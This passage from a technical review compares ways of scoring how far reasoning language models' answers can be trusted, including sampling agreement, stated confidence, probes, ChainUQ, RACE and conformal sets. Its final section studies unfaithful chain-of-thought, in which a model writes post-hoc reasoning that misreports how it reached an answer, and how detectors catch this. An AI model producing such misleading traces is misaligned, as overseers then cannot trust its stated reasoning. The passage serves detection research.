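Some versions of semantic entropy also use token probabilities, which may be a problem for reasoning models. In *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested one such version on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Its AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.56 across five reasoning models. A related score that groups answers by similarity and doesn't need token probabilities reached 0.74 to 0.78. Inflated token probabilities would produce such a gap, but the two scores differ in other ways too.

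Agreement often does better than the other standard scores on the same data. On GSM8K, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.891 for agreement, 0.694 for perplexity and 0.636 for verbalized confidence.

Its main weakness is that a model can repeat the same mistake. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* measures this as the chance that two wrong answers to a question are identical. If $n$ runs are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, this chance is

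$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

For example, if five runs give the wrong answers 12, 12, 12, 15 and 40, then $C$ is 6/20, or 0.3.

The experiment used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode. The table gives the average $C$, with arrows from the value with reasoning off to the value with reasoning on.

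| Question set | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 → 0.509 | 0.297 → 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 → 0.263 | 0.096 → 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 → 0.253 | 0.163 → 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 → 0.771 | 0.609 → 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 → 0.748 | 0.590 → 0.771 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers to the same problem matched each other more often with reasoning on than with it off. Reasoning also corrects many errors, so the two modes get different problems wrong, which could account for the increase. But the increase remained in nine of the comparisons when they included only problems on which both modes had made at least two errors, and the tenth had too few such problems to test. The evidence comes from only two models of the same family.

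Turning reasoning on made agreement a modestly worse confidence score. On MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.918 for the smaller model and from 0.956 to 0.939 for the larger one. On the other four sets combined, it fell from 0.869 to 0.805 for the smaller model and from 0.893 to 0.830 for the larger one. But the share of problems that a model got wrong in more than half of its runs also fell, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%. Welch and colleagues found that reasoning usually improved agreement as a score, so the direction of the effect seems to depend on the models and tasks.

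Agreement is much less useful for the most confident errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers that a model gave a probability of at least 95%. Among these, agreement had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B, close to chance. The entropy of the model's output probabilities did better, at 0.686 and 0.732, so the small remaining probabilities still carried some information.

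A mismatch flag could help when repeated runs agree on an answer that their reasoning doesn't support. In Anthropic's triangle example, the model derived 24 but answered 48. If ten runs all did this, agreement between runs would be 100%, but every run would contain a mismatch. The flag can't help if every run argues for the same wrong answer and then gives it.

Agreement also gives one score to a question, while a mismatch flag applies to a single run. This matters when choosing between several answers to the same question. Bahuguna found that correct runs had odds above 22,000 to one slightly more often than wrong runs (82.0% against 76.2%) when all questions were pooled, but found no reliable difference between correct and wrong runs on the same question. Iwase and colleagues had models rewrite the ends of their outputs and found that the stability of the answer separated right from wrong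 runs on the same question, typically with an AUROC of about 0.7. Stability beat the other scores they tried in 15 of 20 combinations of model and question set. The mismatch counts from Lin and colleagues pool different questions, so they can't show whether a mismatch would help with this choice.

### Verbalized confidence

Verbalized confidence is the easiest score to obtain. The user asks the model for a percentage or a phrase such as "almost certain", which takes one run, a few extra tokens and no access to the model's probabilities. But the stated confidence can change with the wording of the prompt, and it may not be coherent. A model might give answer A with 100% confidence in one run and answer B with 95% in the next.

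*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models built on the same four base models. All had about 32 billion parameters. Each model was prompted to work out an answer, assess its confidence, and choose one of ten confidence levels. Across six question sets, the reasoning models did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons.

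ECE on TriviaQA was 0.129 for Qwen2.5-Instruct and 0.042 for a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Better accuracy doesn't explain all the gains. On another set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 percentage points less accurate than its ordinary counterpart, but its ECE was lower (0.209 against 0.246) and its AUROC was higher (0.721 against 0.643).

Yoon and colleagues attribute reasoning models' better calibration to the way these models explore alternatives and reconsider. Calibration improved steadily as the models' reasoning traces continued, and it got worse when the researchers removed passages where the models did this. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when the prompt included examples of this kind of reasoning. However, three of the reasoning models rarely considered their own confidence unless the researchers forced them to, so their calibration could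 be worse in normal use.

The exceptions to the 33 wins include some multiple-choice questions on which the ordinary models separated right from wrong answers better than the reasoning models did. The ordinary models tended to state 95% confidence when their result was among the options. When it wasn't, they chose the nearest option and stated 85%. The second case is a mismatch, since the trace reached one value and the final answer was another. Mismatch and lower stated confidence went together here, although Yoon and colleagues consider this an unfair advantage because the question itself reveals the error by omitting the model's result.

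Mei and colleagues report less encouraging results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini, all from around the start of 2025. The models often gave wrong answers with a stated confidence above 85%, and more reasoning made them more overconfident, especially on questions they got wrong. Having a model look for flaws in the first reasoning trace and then rate the answer improved calibration for o3-mini and R1 but worsened it for Claude.

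These findings conflict only partly with those of Yoon and colleagues, who mainly compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, whereas Mei and colleagues compared more reasoning with less in models that already reason. A first stretch of reasoning could improve calibration even if a longer one makes it worse. But Yoon and colleagues also found that calibration improved as a trace got longer, so some disagreement remains.

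The result could arise partly because more reasoning changes which questions the model gets wrong. Suppose a model gets 20 questions wrong with little reasoning, stating 60% confidence on ten and 95% on the other ten. If more reasoning corrects only the ten uncertain answers, average confidence on errors rises from 77.5% to 95%, even though the model is no more confident about any question it still gets wrong. Comparing confidence only on questions that stay wrong at every level of reasoning would remove this effect.

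In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) found the opposite trend on wrong answers. They tested a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 270 questions and controlled how long it reasoned. Without reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, this rose to 0.80. Average confidence stayed near 95% on correct answers and fell to about 80% on wrong ones.

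Podolak and Verma also compared stated confidence with semantic entropy using a similar number of tokens for each. Semantic entropy, computed from ten short answers without reasoning (about 218 tokens in total), had an AUROC of 0.88. Stated confidence, taken from a single answer with about 223 tokens of reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.72. The gap was small on factual questions (0.89 against 0.84) and larger on mathematics (0.86 against 0.73). Reasoning raised overall accuracy from 37% to 55%. Podolak and Verma describe the two scores as close, which applies mainly to the factual questions.

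They then gave the trace alone to GPT-4o-mini, had it predict the final answer, and used the entropy of its predictions as a confidence score. For traces of about 3,400 tokens, this score had an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 for the model's own stated confidence. The two scores had a correlation of 0.57, so they often ranked individual answers differently. GPT-4o-mini may also have known some of the answers without the trace.

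This suggests that a trace can reveal useful uncertainty even when it matches the final answer. Reducing the reader's predictions to a yes-or-no mismatch flag would discard the difference between a trace that clearly supports B and one that only leans toward it.

Podolak and Verma conclude that the model cannot usefully assess its confidence until it has explored different answers in writing. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, provide evidence against this, though from smaller models. They trained a probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. The probe explained up to 55% of the variation in how often the model would answer new questions correctly. The activations therefore already contained information about likely accuracy, even if the model couldn't report it.

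Miao and Ungar also looked for directions in the activations that correspond to high accuracy and to high stated confidence. They compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. With a prompt for confidence alone, the similarity reached 0.26. With a prompt to solve the problem and rate confidence together, it fell as low as −0.63. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect".

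The name may be misleading, because they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had done any reasoning. The result shows that asking the model to do both tasks changes how it represents confidence, but not that writing out its reasoning has this effect. They also report similar steering effects with activations taken after the answer, but the comparison of the two prompts would need to be repeated with those activations.

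*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) placed a probe between the trace and the answer and found it much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. Training Qwen3-14B to state the probe's estimate reduced its ECE from 0.178 to 0.024 on familiar question sets and from 0.542 to 0.113 on new ones. The probe was less useful for choosing between several answers to the same question, where it did about as well as a majority vote.

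### Mismatch beside the other measures

No published study appears to compare a plain mismatch flag with these measures on the same answers. The closest comparison is the HotpotQA experiment by Wang and colleagues, which includes a score for how well a reasoning trace supports the model's answers. Alone, this score had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.69, lower than the 0.74 to 0.78 for the score that groups final answers by similarity.

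Unlike a mismatch flag, the support score averages the entropy of five answers from separate runs, all scored against the main trace, so it includes some between-trace uncertainty. A separate model with 8 billion parameters calculates the score from a shortened trace. That model shortens the trace by picking out the steps that lead to the answer, which could remove evidence of a mismatch. The result suggests that support from the trace is informative but weaker than agreement, but it doesn't show how a plain mismatch flag would perform.

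Ranking the measures by AUROCs from different studies would be misleading. On multiple-choice questions, for instance, lucky guesses limit how well any score can do. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy and $c$ the chance of guessing correctly. If the model either knows the answer or guesses at random, the share it knows is $k = (a - c)/(1 - c)$. A lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one, so the highest possible AUROC is

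$$\frac{k + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k)\,c}{a}.$$

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors* applies this limit to Gemma-3-12B on GPQA-Diamond. The model's accuracy was 38.6%, which gives a maximum of 0.735, and agreement scored 0.605. On the legal questions that Lin and colleagues used, a random guess is right only one time in 16, so their trained model's accuracy of 58.5% gives a maximum of about 0.98. The mismatch flag scored 0.59 on these questions, which is close to Gemma's 0.605 but much further below the maximum.

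A fair test would record every confidence measure for the same runs, then check whether adding the mismatch flag improves predictions of which answers are wrong. Until someone runs this test, the measures can be compared only by what they detect and what they require.

| Signal | Uncertainty it detects | Runs needed | Access needed | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | Within-trace | One | Token probabilities | Close to 1 once the trace contains an answer, right or wrong |
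| Sampling agreement | Both kinds combined | Several, often ten | Final answers | Misses errors that recur in most runs |
| Semantic entropy | Both kinds combined, for free-form answers | Several, often ten | Final answers and a model to group them; token probabilities in some versions | Misses recurring errors; can group answers wrongly |
| Verbalized confidence | Not clearly either kind; partly reflects doubts in the trace | One | Text output | Often high on wrong answers; depends on the prompt |
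| Probe for correctness | Information in the activations about likely accuracy | One | Activations, and graded answers for training | Little help in choosing between runs |
| Mismatch flag | Within-trace, if the mismatch arose by chance | One, plus a judge model or text matching | Full trace and final answer | Misses errors that the trace supports; also flags mismatches caused by training |

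## Confidence scores built from reasoning consistency

A mismatch flag is too weak to use as a confidence score by itself, but it might improve a stronger one. Several recent methods start from a base confidence, add evidence about whether the reasoning supports the answer, and fit the combination to answers of known correctness. Most beat their baselines, but few of the experiments separately measure how much of the gain comes from the consistency evidence.

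The likelihood ratio of 1.8 from Lin and colleagues' legal experiment shows how such evidence could change a score. If another score gives an answer an 80% chance of being right, the odds that it is wrong are 0.25. A mismatch multiplies those odds by 1.8, which lowers the confidence to 69%, while a match multiplies them by 0.76, which raises it to 84%.

This calculation assumes that the mismatch adds new information. If the mismatch was an unlikely draw, the answer's low token probability already reflects it, and counting both would make the confidence too low. Fitting the two signals together avoids the double counting. In the simplest version, $s$ is the base confidence, $v$ is the evidence about consistency, and logistic regression chooses the weights $\beta$:

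$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(-\beta_0 - \beta_1 \ln\frac{s}{1-s} - \beta_2 v\bigr)}.$$

If $v$ adds nothing to $s$, then $\beta_2$ comes out close to zero.

### ChainUQ

*ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows this method closely. In its main experiments, Llama-3.1-8B answers questions using passages or facts in the prompt, writing up to eight short numbered steps and then a conclusion.

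The first stage is a small network with about 2 million parameters that reads Llama's internal activations. It summarizes the conclusion and the whole response separately, compares the two summaries, and gives a raw confidence between 0 and 1. Yu and colleagues trained it on HotpotQA to predict whether the conclusion was correct.

The second stage collects more evidence about the response, including raw scores for the individual steps, statistics on token probabilities, and the distance between the average activations of the steps and those of the conclusion. A judge model, Mistral-Small-24B, also marks each step as acceptable or not, based on whether the passages support it, whether it fits the earlier steps, and whether it helps establish the conclusion.

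A calibrator then makes two estimates of the chance that the answer is right. The anchor, $s_{\mathrm{an}}$, uses only the raw confidence. The other, $s_{\mathrm{re}}$, also uses the evidence from the second stage. The calibrator sorts answers into bins by $s_{\mathrm{re}}$ and gives each bin $b$ the weight $\alpha_b$ that best fits a set of graded answers:

$$\tilde{s} = \alpha_b\, s_{\mathrm{re}} + (1-\alpha_b)\, s_{\mathrm{an}}.$$

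For example, an anchor of 0.70, a second estimate of 0.30 and a weight of 0.75 give 0.40. Finally, isotonic regression adjusts the results with a curve that never falls as the score rises.

The table gives the results for Llama. The arrows run from isotonic regression on the raw confidence alone to the full calibrator.

| Question set | AUROC, ChainUQ and best baseline | ECE | Brier score | Graded answers for fitting | How answers were graded |
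|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.759, 0.749 | 0.020 → 0.011 | 0.157 → 0.049 | 3,702 | Judge model |
| MuSiQue | 0.625, 0.624 | 0.017 → 0.020 | 0.224 → 0.159 | 1,208 | Judge model |
| bAbI | 0.658, 0.644 | 0.036 → 0.020 | 0.197 → 0.148 | 1,987 | Judge model |
| StrategyQA | 0.751, 0.726 | 0.038 → 0.033 | 0.111 → 0.109 | 160 | Exact match |

The gains in AUROC are small, and on MuSiQue the difference is negligible. Yu and colleagues report that calibration error fell by up to 45%. That figure comes from HotpotQA, where the error fell from 2.0 to 1.1 percentage points. The error rose slightly on MuSiQue.

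They also compute calibration error in a nonstandard way, treating a score of 0.1 as 90% confidence that the answer is wrong and putting it in the same bin as a score of 0.9. Errors in opposite directions can then cancel. For example, if half of all answers score 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, and the other half score 0.1 and are never right, ordinary ECE is 0.10 but theirs is zero.

Yu and colleagues say the method transfers to new question sets without further fine-tuning. This is true of the first stage, which they trained only on HotpotQA. But they refitted the calibrator on graded answers from each new set, so a user would also need graded answers for any new set.

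### Where ChainUQ's gains come from

The fall in the Brier score on HotpotQA, from 0.157 to 0.049, is more striking than the change in ECE. Better calibration can't explain it, since the calibration error was already small, so the second stage must separate right answers from wrong ones much better than the raw confidence does. If the final score is about as well calibrated as the ECE suggests, a Brier score this low requires an AUROC of at least 0.87.

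The reported AUROC of 0.759 therefore seems to describe the first stage alone, partly because the accuracy in the same table is too low for the final score. Among the 90% of HotpotQA answers on which the final score is most decisive, it misjudges whether the answer is right in only 4.1% of cases. Even if it misjudged the other 10%, its overall accuracy would be about 86%, but the table lists 77.9%. The comparison with earlier methods therefore provides little evidence about reasoning consistency, because the judge's verdicts are used only in the second stage.

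The ablation experiments don't show which evidence matters. They remove four parts of the first-stage network, and the Brier score on HotpotQA stays between 0.051 and 0.055. No experiment removes the judge's verdicts or any other group of second-stage features. The verdicts are the most likely source of the improvement because they are the only evidence from outside Llama.

When the judge marks steps, it sees the question, the passages, the steps and the model's conclusion, but not the reference answer, so that answer can't leak directly into its verdicts. The same judge does see the reference answer in a separate task, where it grades the conclusion. If it misreads a correct conclusion as wrong, it may also reject the steps that led there, and the step verdicts would then predict the judge's own grading mistakes. Such mistakes are probably too rare to explain most of the gain, since two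 larger judges agreed with its grades about 96% of the time on HotpotQA.

A simpler explanation for the gain is that the judge can often work out the answer itself. It has three times as many parameters as Llama, and it reads the passages that contain the evidence. A step such as "the asked ability is therefore leadership" restates the answer, so judging that step is practically the same as judging the answer. Yu and colleagues don't compare ChainUQ with asking the judge whether the conclusion is right, so the gain could come from a larger model's second opinion and have little to do with consistency.

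The second stage hardly helped on StrategyQA, the only set where answers were graded by exact matching. The same is true of the three other models tested. The Brier score improved by 0.002 to 0.010 on StrategyQA and by 0.105 to 0.170 on HotpotQA. This is consistent with the worry about shared grading mistakes, but StrategyQA also had only 160 graded answers for fitting, which is very few for a calibrator with this many features.

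ChainUQ's printed examples contain few mismatches. In one, a question asks Llama which of two films has the older director. The trace correctly gives the birth years as 1976 and 1960, but then treats 1976 as earlier and names the wrong film. This is close to a mismatch, because the facts in the trace support the other film. The judge rejects only the last step, and confidence falls from 0.758 to 0.242. In the other five examples, the steps lead to the answer whether or not it is right. ChainUQ's evidence is therefore mostly about whether the reasoning is sound, which is a broader question than whether the answer follows from it.

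### RACE and its four parts

Wang and colleagues measured how much each kind of evidence contributes to RACE, the method used in the HotpotQA experiment in the previous section. RACE compares a model's main output with five sampled ones, using shortened traces, and adds up four scores, each of which is higher when there is more reason for doubt.

The table shows how well each score alone detects wrong answers on HotpotQA, and how much the AUROC of the total falls when that score is removed. The ranges cover five reasoning models.

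| Score | What it measures | AUROC alone | Loss when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between traces | How strongly the sampled traces contradict each step of the main trace | 0.75–0.80 | 0.020–0.033 |
| Answer uncertainty | How spread out the sampled answers are in meaning | 0.74–0.78 | 0.002–0.022 |
| Support for the answers | Average token entropy of the sampled answers, given the main trace | 0.67–0.69 | 0.002–0.007 |
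| Discarded content | Share of the names and other entities in the full trace that are missing from the shortened one | 0.51–0.57 | 0.001–0.004 |

Of the four scores, the support score is the closest to a measure of mismatch, but it adds little to the other three. Disagreement between traces adds the most. For one model, a distilled 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, disagreement alone did as well as all four scores together.

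Comparing traces can reveal that a model is guessing even when its answers mostly agree. Asked where the headquarters of a multinational company founded by Robert Smith is, a small reasoning model answered New York in three of four outputs. The traces behind those answers named different companies, including Smith Barney and Ogilvy, which shows that the model was guessing. Sampling agreement is fairly high here, and each answer fits its own trace, so neither agreement nor a mismatch flag would give much reason to doubt the answer.

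Removing the support score may cause only a small loss partly because the score overlaps with the one for answer uncertainty. Wang and colleagues present the support score as an estimate of the mutual information between trace and answer, with the sign reversed. But it measures the entropy of an answer given a trace, which corresponds to the within-trace uncertainty and equals the total answer entropy minus the mutual information. RACE therefore counts answer entropy twice, once in each score.

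Equal weights could also hide the support score's value. Wang and colleagues fitted the four weights on the first 20% of a question set and tested them on the rest. In all four tests, the support score had the highest weight or tied for it (0.34 to 0.49 of the total), and the AUROC rose by 0.004 to 0.045. A large weight doesn't prove a large contribution, because the weights depend on each score's units, but an ablation with fitted weights might give different results.

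RACE had a higher AUROC than every other method in 27 of 28 combinations of reasoning model and question set. Its total score isn't a probability, so anyone who wants calibrated confidence would still have to fit it to graded answers.

### Counting tokens

RACE and ChainUQ both need extra models to process the trace. Two earlier methods from 2025, CoT-UQ and the attention-chain method (UQAC), use the model's own token probabilities instead. Both focus on the parts of the trace that matter most for the answer. UQAC works backward through the trace from the answer, using the model's attention weights, which indicate how much each token draws on earlier ones. It then multiplies the probabilities of the tokens it finds.

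In *Probability Is Not Enough*, Li and colleagues tested whether those probabilities explain UQAC's better calibration. They kept its selected tokens but replaced each probability, first with the average over the whole trace and then with a single constant for all of a model's traces on one question set. Both replacements generally improved calibration.

With a constant, the score depends only on how many tokens UQAC selects. If the constant is 0.95, five tokens give a confidence of 77% and 20 tokens give 36%. UQAC may therefore improve calibration mainly by lowering confidence on traces with many selected tokens.

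This led Li and colleagues to a method based on counting, Divergent Token Confidence. A second, usually smaller model reads the finished trace, and both models predict each next token. The method compares the two sets of probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when they are identical and has a fixed maximum. A token counts as divergent if the value is above a threshold chosen for that family of models. With $m$ divergent tokens, confidence is

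$$0.95 - 0.09\,m \quad \text{for } m < 10,$$

and 0.05 for ten or more. A second version raises the trace's average token probability to the power $m+4$.

Across eight open-weight models and four sets of mathematics problems, the two versions had average calibration errors of 0.130 and 0.132, compared with 0.327 to 0.424 for the standard scores based on the whole sequence. But Li and colleagues calculated these errors on samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On such a sample, a score that is usually around 90% has an error of about 0.40 even if it ranks answers well.

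Because the samples were balanced, the confidence scores may also not match accuracy in ordinary use. Suppose that 70% of answers with a certain score are right in a balanced sample. If the model's real accuracy is 10%, only about 21% of its answers with that score are right, and if its real accuracy is 80%, about 90% are. The accuracy of the models in this study ranged from 9.1% to 89.2%, depending on the problems, so no single formula could be calibrated on all of them.

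AUROC doesn't depend on the balance, and it shows a more modest advantage:

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Divergent tokens, count only | 0.753 |
| Divergent tokens with average token probability | 0.808 |
| Length-adjusted probability of the whole sequence | 0.738 |
| Stated confidence | 0.735 |
| UQAC | 0.616 |
| Trained step-checking model | 0.904 |

The count of divergent tokens works best on easier problems. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, it had an AUROC of 0.838, compared with 0.670 for sequence probability. For Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2025, the count had an AUROC of only 0.601, while sequence probability had 0.790. The formula gives the same confidence to every trace with ten or more divergent tokens, which may include most traces on hard competition problems. Length could also explain some of the count's success, since a longer trace has more chances to contain a divergent token.

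The method also works when a model's token probabilities are unavailable, because two other models can read the trace. Li and colleagues used it to correct the stated confidence of DeepSeek-V3.2 on AIME 2024. The correction lowered the model's confidence and reduced calibration error on the balanced sample from 0.408 to 0.063. It barely improved how well the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC rose from 0.855 to 0.858).

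Counting divergent tokens doesn't measure whether the answer follows from the trace. A model could argue for B and answer C even if the two models agreed on every token of its reasoning. If the smaller model expected B after that trace, the answer token might count as divergent, but one token would lower the confidence by only 9 percentage points. The trained step-checking model, which scores each line of reasoning, ranked answers much better than the count did.

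### Answer sets with a guarantee

The methods so far attach a number to one answer. Conformal prediction instead produces a set of answers and guarantees how often such sets contain a correct one. In *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models*, Li and colleagues extended this idea to pairs of a trace and an answer. Their method, CoRAP, has three thresholds:

1. It samples a response and keeps it only if its average log-probability per token is above $\lambda_1$.
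2. It stops sampling when the best response so far has an average above $\lambda_2$ and its answer has a probability above $\lambda_3$ given its own trace.
3. If this never happens, it stops after 16 samples.

The third threshold, $\lambda_3$, is the consistency check described earlier. Li and colleagues chose the thresholds by testing many combinations on 1,500 questions with known answers and reference explanations. A combination fails on a question if no response in its set has both the correct answer and an acceptable trace.

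A low failure count could be luck, so each combination has to pass a statistical test. With $n$ questions, $S$ failures and a target failure rate $\alpha$, the p-value is

$$p = P\bigl(\mathrm{Binomial}(n, \alpha) \le S\bigr).$$

Suppose the target is 30%, which would mean 450 failures in 1,500 questions. A combination with 420 failures has a p-value of about 0.05, and one with 410 has a p-value of about 0.01. Testing more combinations makes it more likely that one passes by chance, so the p-value limit has to be stricter. With ten combinations and a total error allowance $\varepsilon$ of 20%, a simple correction sets the limit at 0.02. Of these two combinations, only the one with 410 failures passes. CoRAP uses the passing combination with the smallest sets and abstains if none passes.

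The failure rate on new questions is at most $\alpha$, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ over the choice of calibration questions. This guarantee requires the calibration and new questions to be independent draws from the same source, and the model's sampling to be independent from one question to the next. A new subject or a change in how users phrase their questions would break the first condition. The guarantee also applies only to the average failure rate across questions, so failures could still be concentrated on the hard ones.

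The guarantee depends on what counts as an acceptable trace. Li and colleagues accept a trace if its ROUGE-L score against the reference explanation is above 0.2. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order, so a trace with a faulty step can easily pass, and a sound argument in different words can fail. They note that another verifier could replace ROUGE-L.

The guarantee also doesn't require the answer to follow from the trace. A response with an acceptable trace and a correct answer counts as a success even if the trace supports a different answer. The consistency check affects only when sampling stops. The guarantee would hold even if the check were useless, because the test would reject thresholds that led to too many failures on the calibration questions. A good check could make the sets smaller, but Li and colleagues don't report results without the check.

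In tests on three models that take images as well as text, CoRAP's failure rates generally stayed at or below their targets, which ranged from 30% to 80%, while those of an earlier method, CP-Router, often exceeded them. On arithmetic questions about pictures of simple shapes, with a target of 40%, CoRAP's sets contained 2.76 responses on average, compared with 5.00 for CP-Router. The targets are lenient, since a set that may lack a correct and properly explained answer 40% of the time is of limited use to someone who has to rely on it.

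### Training with reasoning confidence

A model could also learn to state better confidence in the first place. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state two numbers after each answer, its confidence in the reasoning ($c_r$) and its confidence in the answer ($c_a$). They build on an earlier method, RLCR, which rewards a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. With $z$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the RLCR reward is

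$$z - (z - c_a)^2.$$

RL-ARC subtracts a further penalty. For a right answer it is $0.4\,(c_a - c_r)^2$, which discourages a gap between the two confidences. For a wrong answer it is $0.15\,c_r^2$, which discourages confidence in the reasoning that led to it.

The results below are averages over six sets of math problems like those used in training and six sets of other questions. Each arrow goes from the RLCR result to the RL-ARC result.

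| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 54.8% → 56.5% | 0.22 → 0.18 | 0.58 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other | 46.0% → 47.3% | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.54 → 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.0% → 66.1% | 0.16 → 0.15 | 0.76 → 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B, other | 51.0% → 51.6% | 0.22 → 0.17 | 0.66 → 0.69 |
| Distilled Llama-8B, mathematics | 52.1% → 56.7% | 0.29 → 0.25 | 0.80 → 0.81 |
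| Distilled Llama-8B, other | 42.1% → 43.3% | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.64 → 0.64 |

Calibration improved in every row, and accuracy was slightly higher too. The ability to rank answers improved clearly only for Qwen3-8B.

Lee and Lee attribute the improvement to the model taking its reasoning into account. But the reward does not check the reasoning, since both penalties depend only on the stated confidences and whether the answer is right. If the answer has a 50% chance of being right, the model maximizes its average reward by stating 47% confidence in the answer and 34% in the reasoning. At 80%, the best values are 78% and 71%. The reasoning confidence is therefore a second, lower estimate of the chance that the answer is right. The model can still use uncertainty about its trace to make that estimate, but it could do the same under RLCR.

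The calculation also shows that RL-ARC rewards slight underconfidence, whereas RLCR rewards stating the true chance. If a model starts out overconfident, lowering its confidence could reduce calibration error without any new information about the reasoning.

The ablation results on the other questions are hard to reconcile with Lee and Lee's explanation. With only the penalty for wrong answers, Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error fell from 0.20 to 0.15, slightly lower than with both penalties. Yet without the penalty for right answers, nothing in the reward links the two confidences, so the model would get the highest reward by always stating zero confidence in its reasoning and leaving its answer confidence unchanged. The prompt asks for the reasoning confidence first, so stating a low number there may have led the model to lower its answer confidence too. The drop may also reflect variation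 between training runs, since with penalty weights of 0.3 and 0.1 instead of 0.4 and 0.15, the error was 0.20, the same as for RLCR.

Lee and Lee also checked whether the gains came from a different spread of confidence values. They shuffled RL-ARC's stated confidences among Qwen2.5-7B's answers, which removes the link between an answer and its confidence. On mathematics, calibration error rose only from 0.18 to 0.19, still below RLCR's 0.22, so most of the gain there came from the overall distribution of confidence. On the other questions, the error rose from 0.16 to 0.19, close to RLCR's 0.20, so the confidence given to each answer mattered more.

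The result most relevant to mismatches is that right answers with wrong or irrelevant reasoning were rarer with RL-ARC than with RLCR or outcome-only training, according to a judge model. Lee and Lee acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes when assessing reasoning. Unlike the consistency rewards discussed earlier, RL-ARC never compares the trace with the answer, so any such improvement would be indirect.

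## Use in diagnosing unreliable reasoning

A diagnostic tool might predict that an answer is wrong, detect that a trace misreports what produced the answer, or locate the step where the reasoning failed. A signal that is good for one of these tasks may be useless for another. For example, if a model makes an arithmetic mistake that leads to a wrong answer, and the trace shows that mistake, the trace has a faulty step but is faithful. If a model instead takes the right answer from a hint and then writes a sound derivation of it, the trace is unfaithful but contains no errors.

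### Traces labeled by people

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, collected reasoning traces from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions covered logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine. Two experts on language-model reasoning labeled each trace faithful or unfaithful, and for each unfaithful trace noted the cause and the steps responsible.

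About 42% of the unfaithful traces were attributed to post-hoc reasoning, where the model writes steps to justify an answer it already has. Most of the rest were spurious chains, whose steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step. A trace can skip steps, or explain only the chosen option, and still lead to the final answer, so many of these cases may not contain a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer.

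The experts could see only the text. Their final agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 81 to 97 out of 100), but they reached it by discussing disagreements and discarding the cases they couldn't resolve. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out that such labels are useful only if people can judge from the text whether it reflects the model's internal reasoning. One printed example gives reason to doubt that they can. The model was asked what "coma" originally stood for. In its trace, it derived the word from the Greek for deep sleep, concluded that the word never stood for a phrase, and correctly chose that option. The experts called the trace unfaithful for overturning earlier reasoning without explanation, but it doesn't appear to overturn any.

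The benchmark also shows that looking for faulty steps is a poor way to find unfaithful traces. One judge model looked for errors in individual steps, and another assessed whether the whole trace was faithful. The whole-trace judge agreed better with the human labels in 14 of 16 combinations of model and question set.

### Right and wrong answers

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used 1,303 of these labeled traces to ask what existing detectors really detect. They first split the traces by whether the final answer was right:

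| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 682 | 107 | 14% |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 | 45% |

Of the unfaithful traces, 69% have wrong answers, so knowing only whether an answer is wrong separates unfaithful from faithful traces fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.696 on the 633 traces that had data for every automatic measure. A real tool wouldn't have the answer key, but the figure is a useful baseline because a detector that scores lower may only be predicting errors.

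The table compares this baseline with several signals. A step counts as unsupported unless a small language model classifies it as following from the question and the earlier steps. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored all 1,303 traces using the question and the response, without access to the correct answer.

| Signal of unfaithfulness | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, right answers | AUROC, wrong answers |
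|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong (needs the answer key) | 0.696 | – | – |
| Step-removal score, reversed | 0.651 | 0.667 | 0.530 |
| Prefix instability, reversed | 0.626 | 0.659 | 0.481 |
| Number of unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Judge model | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

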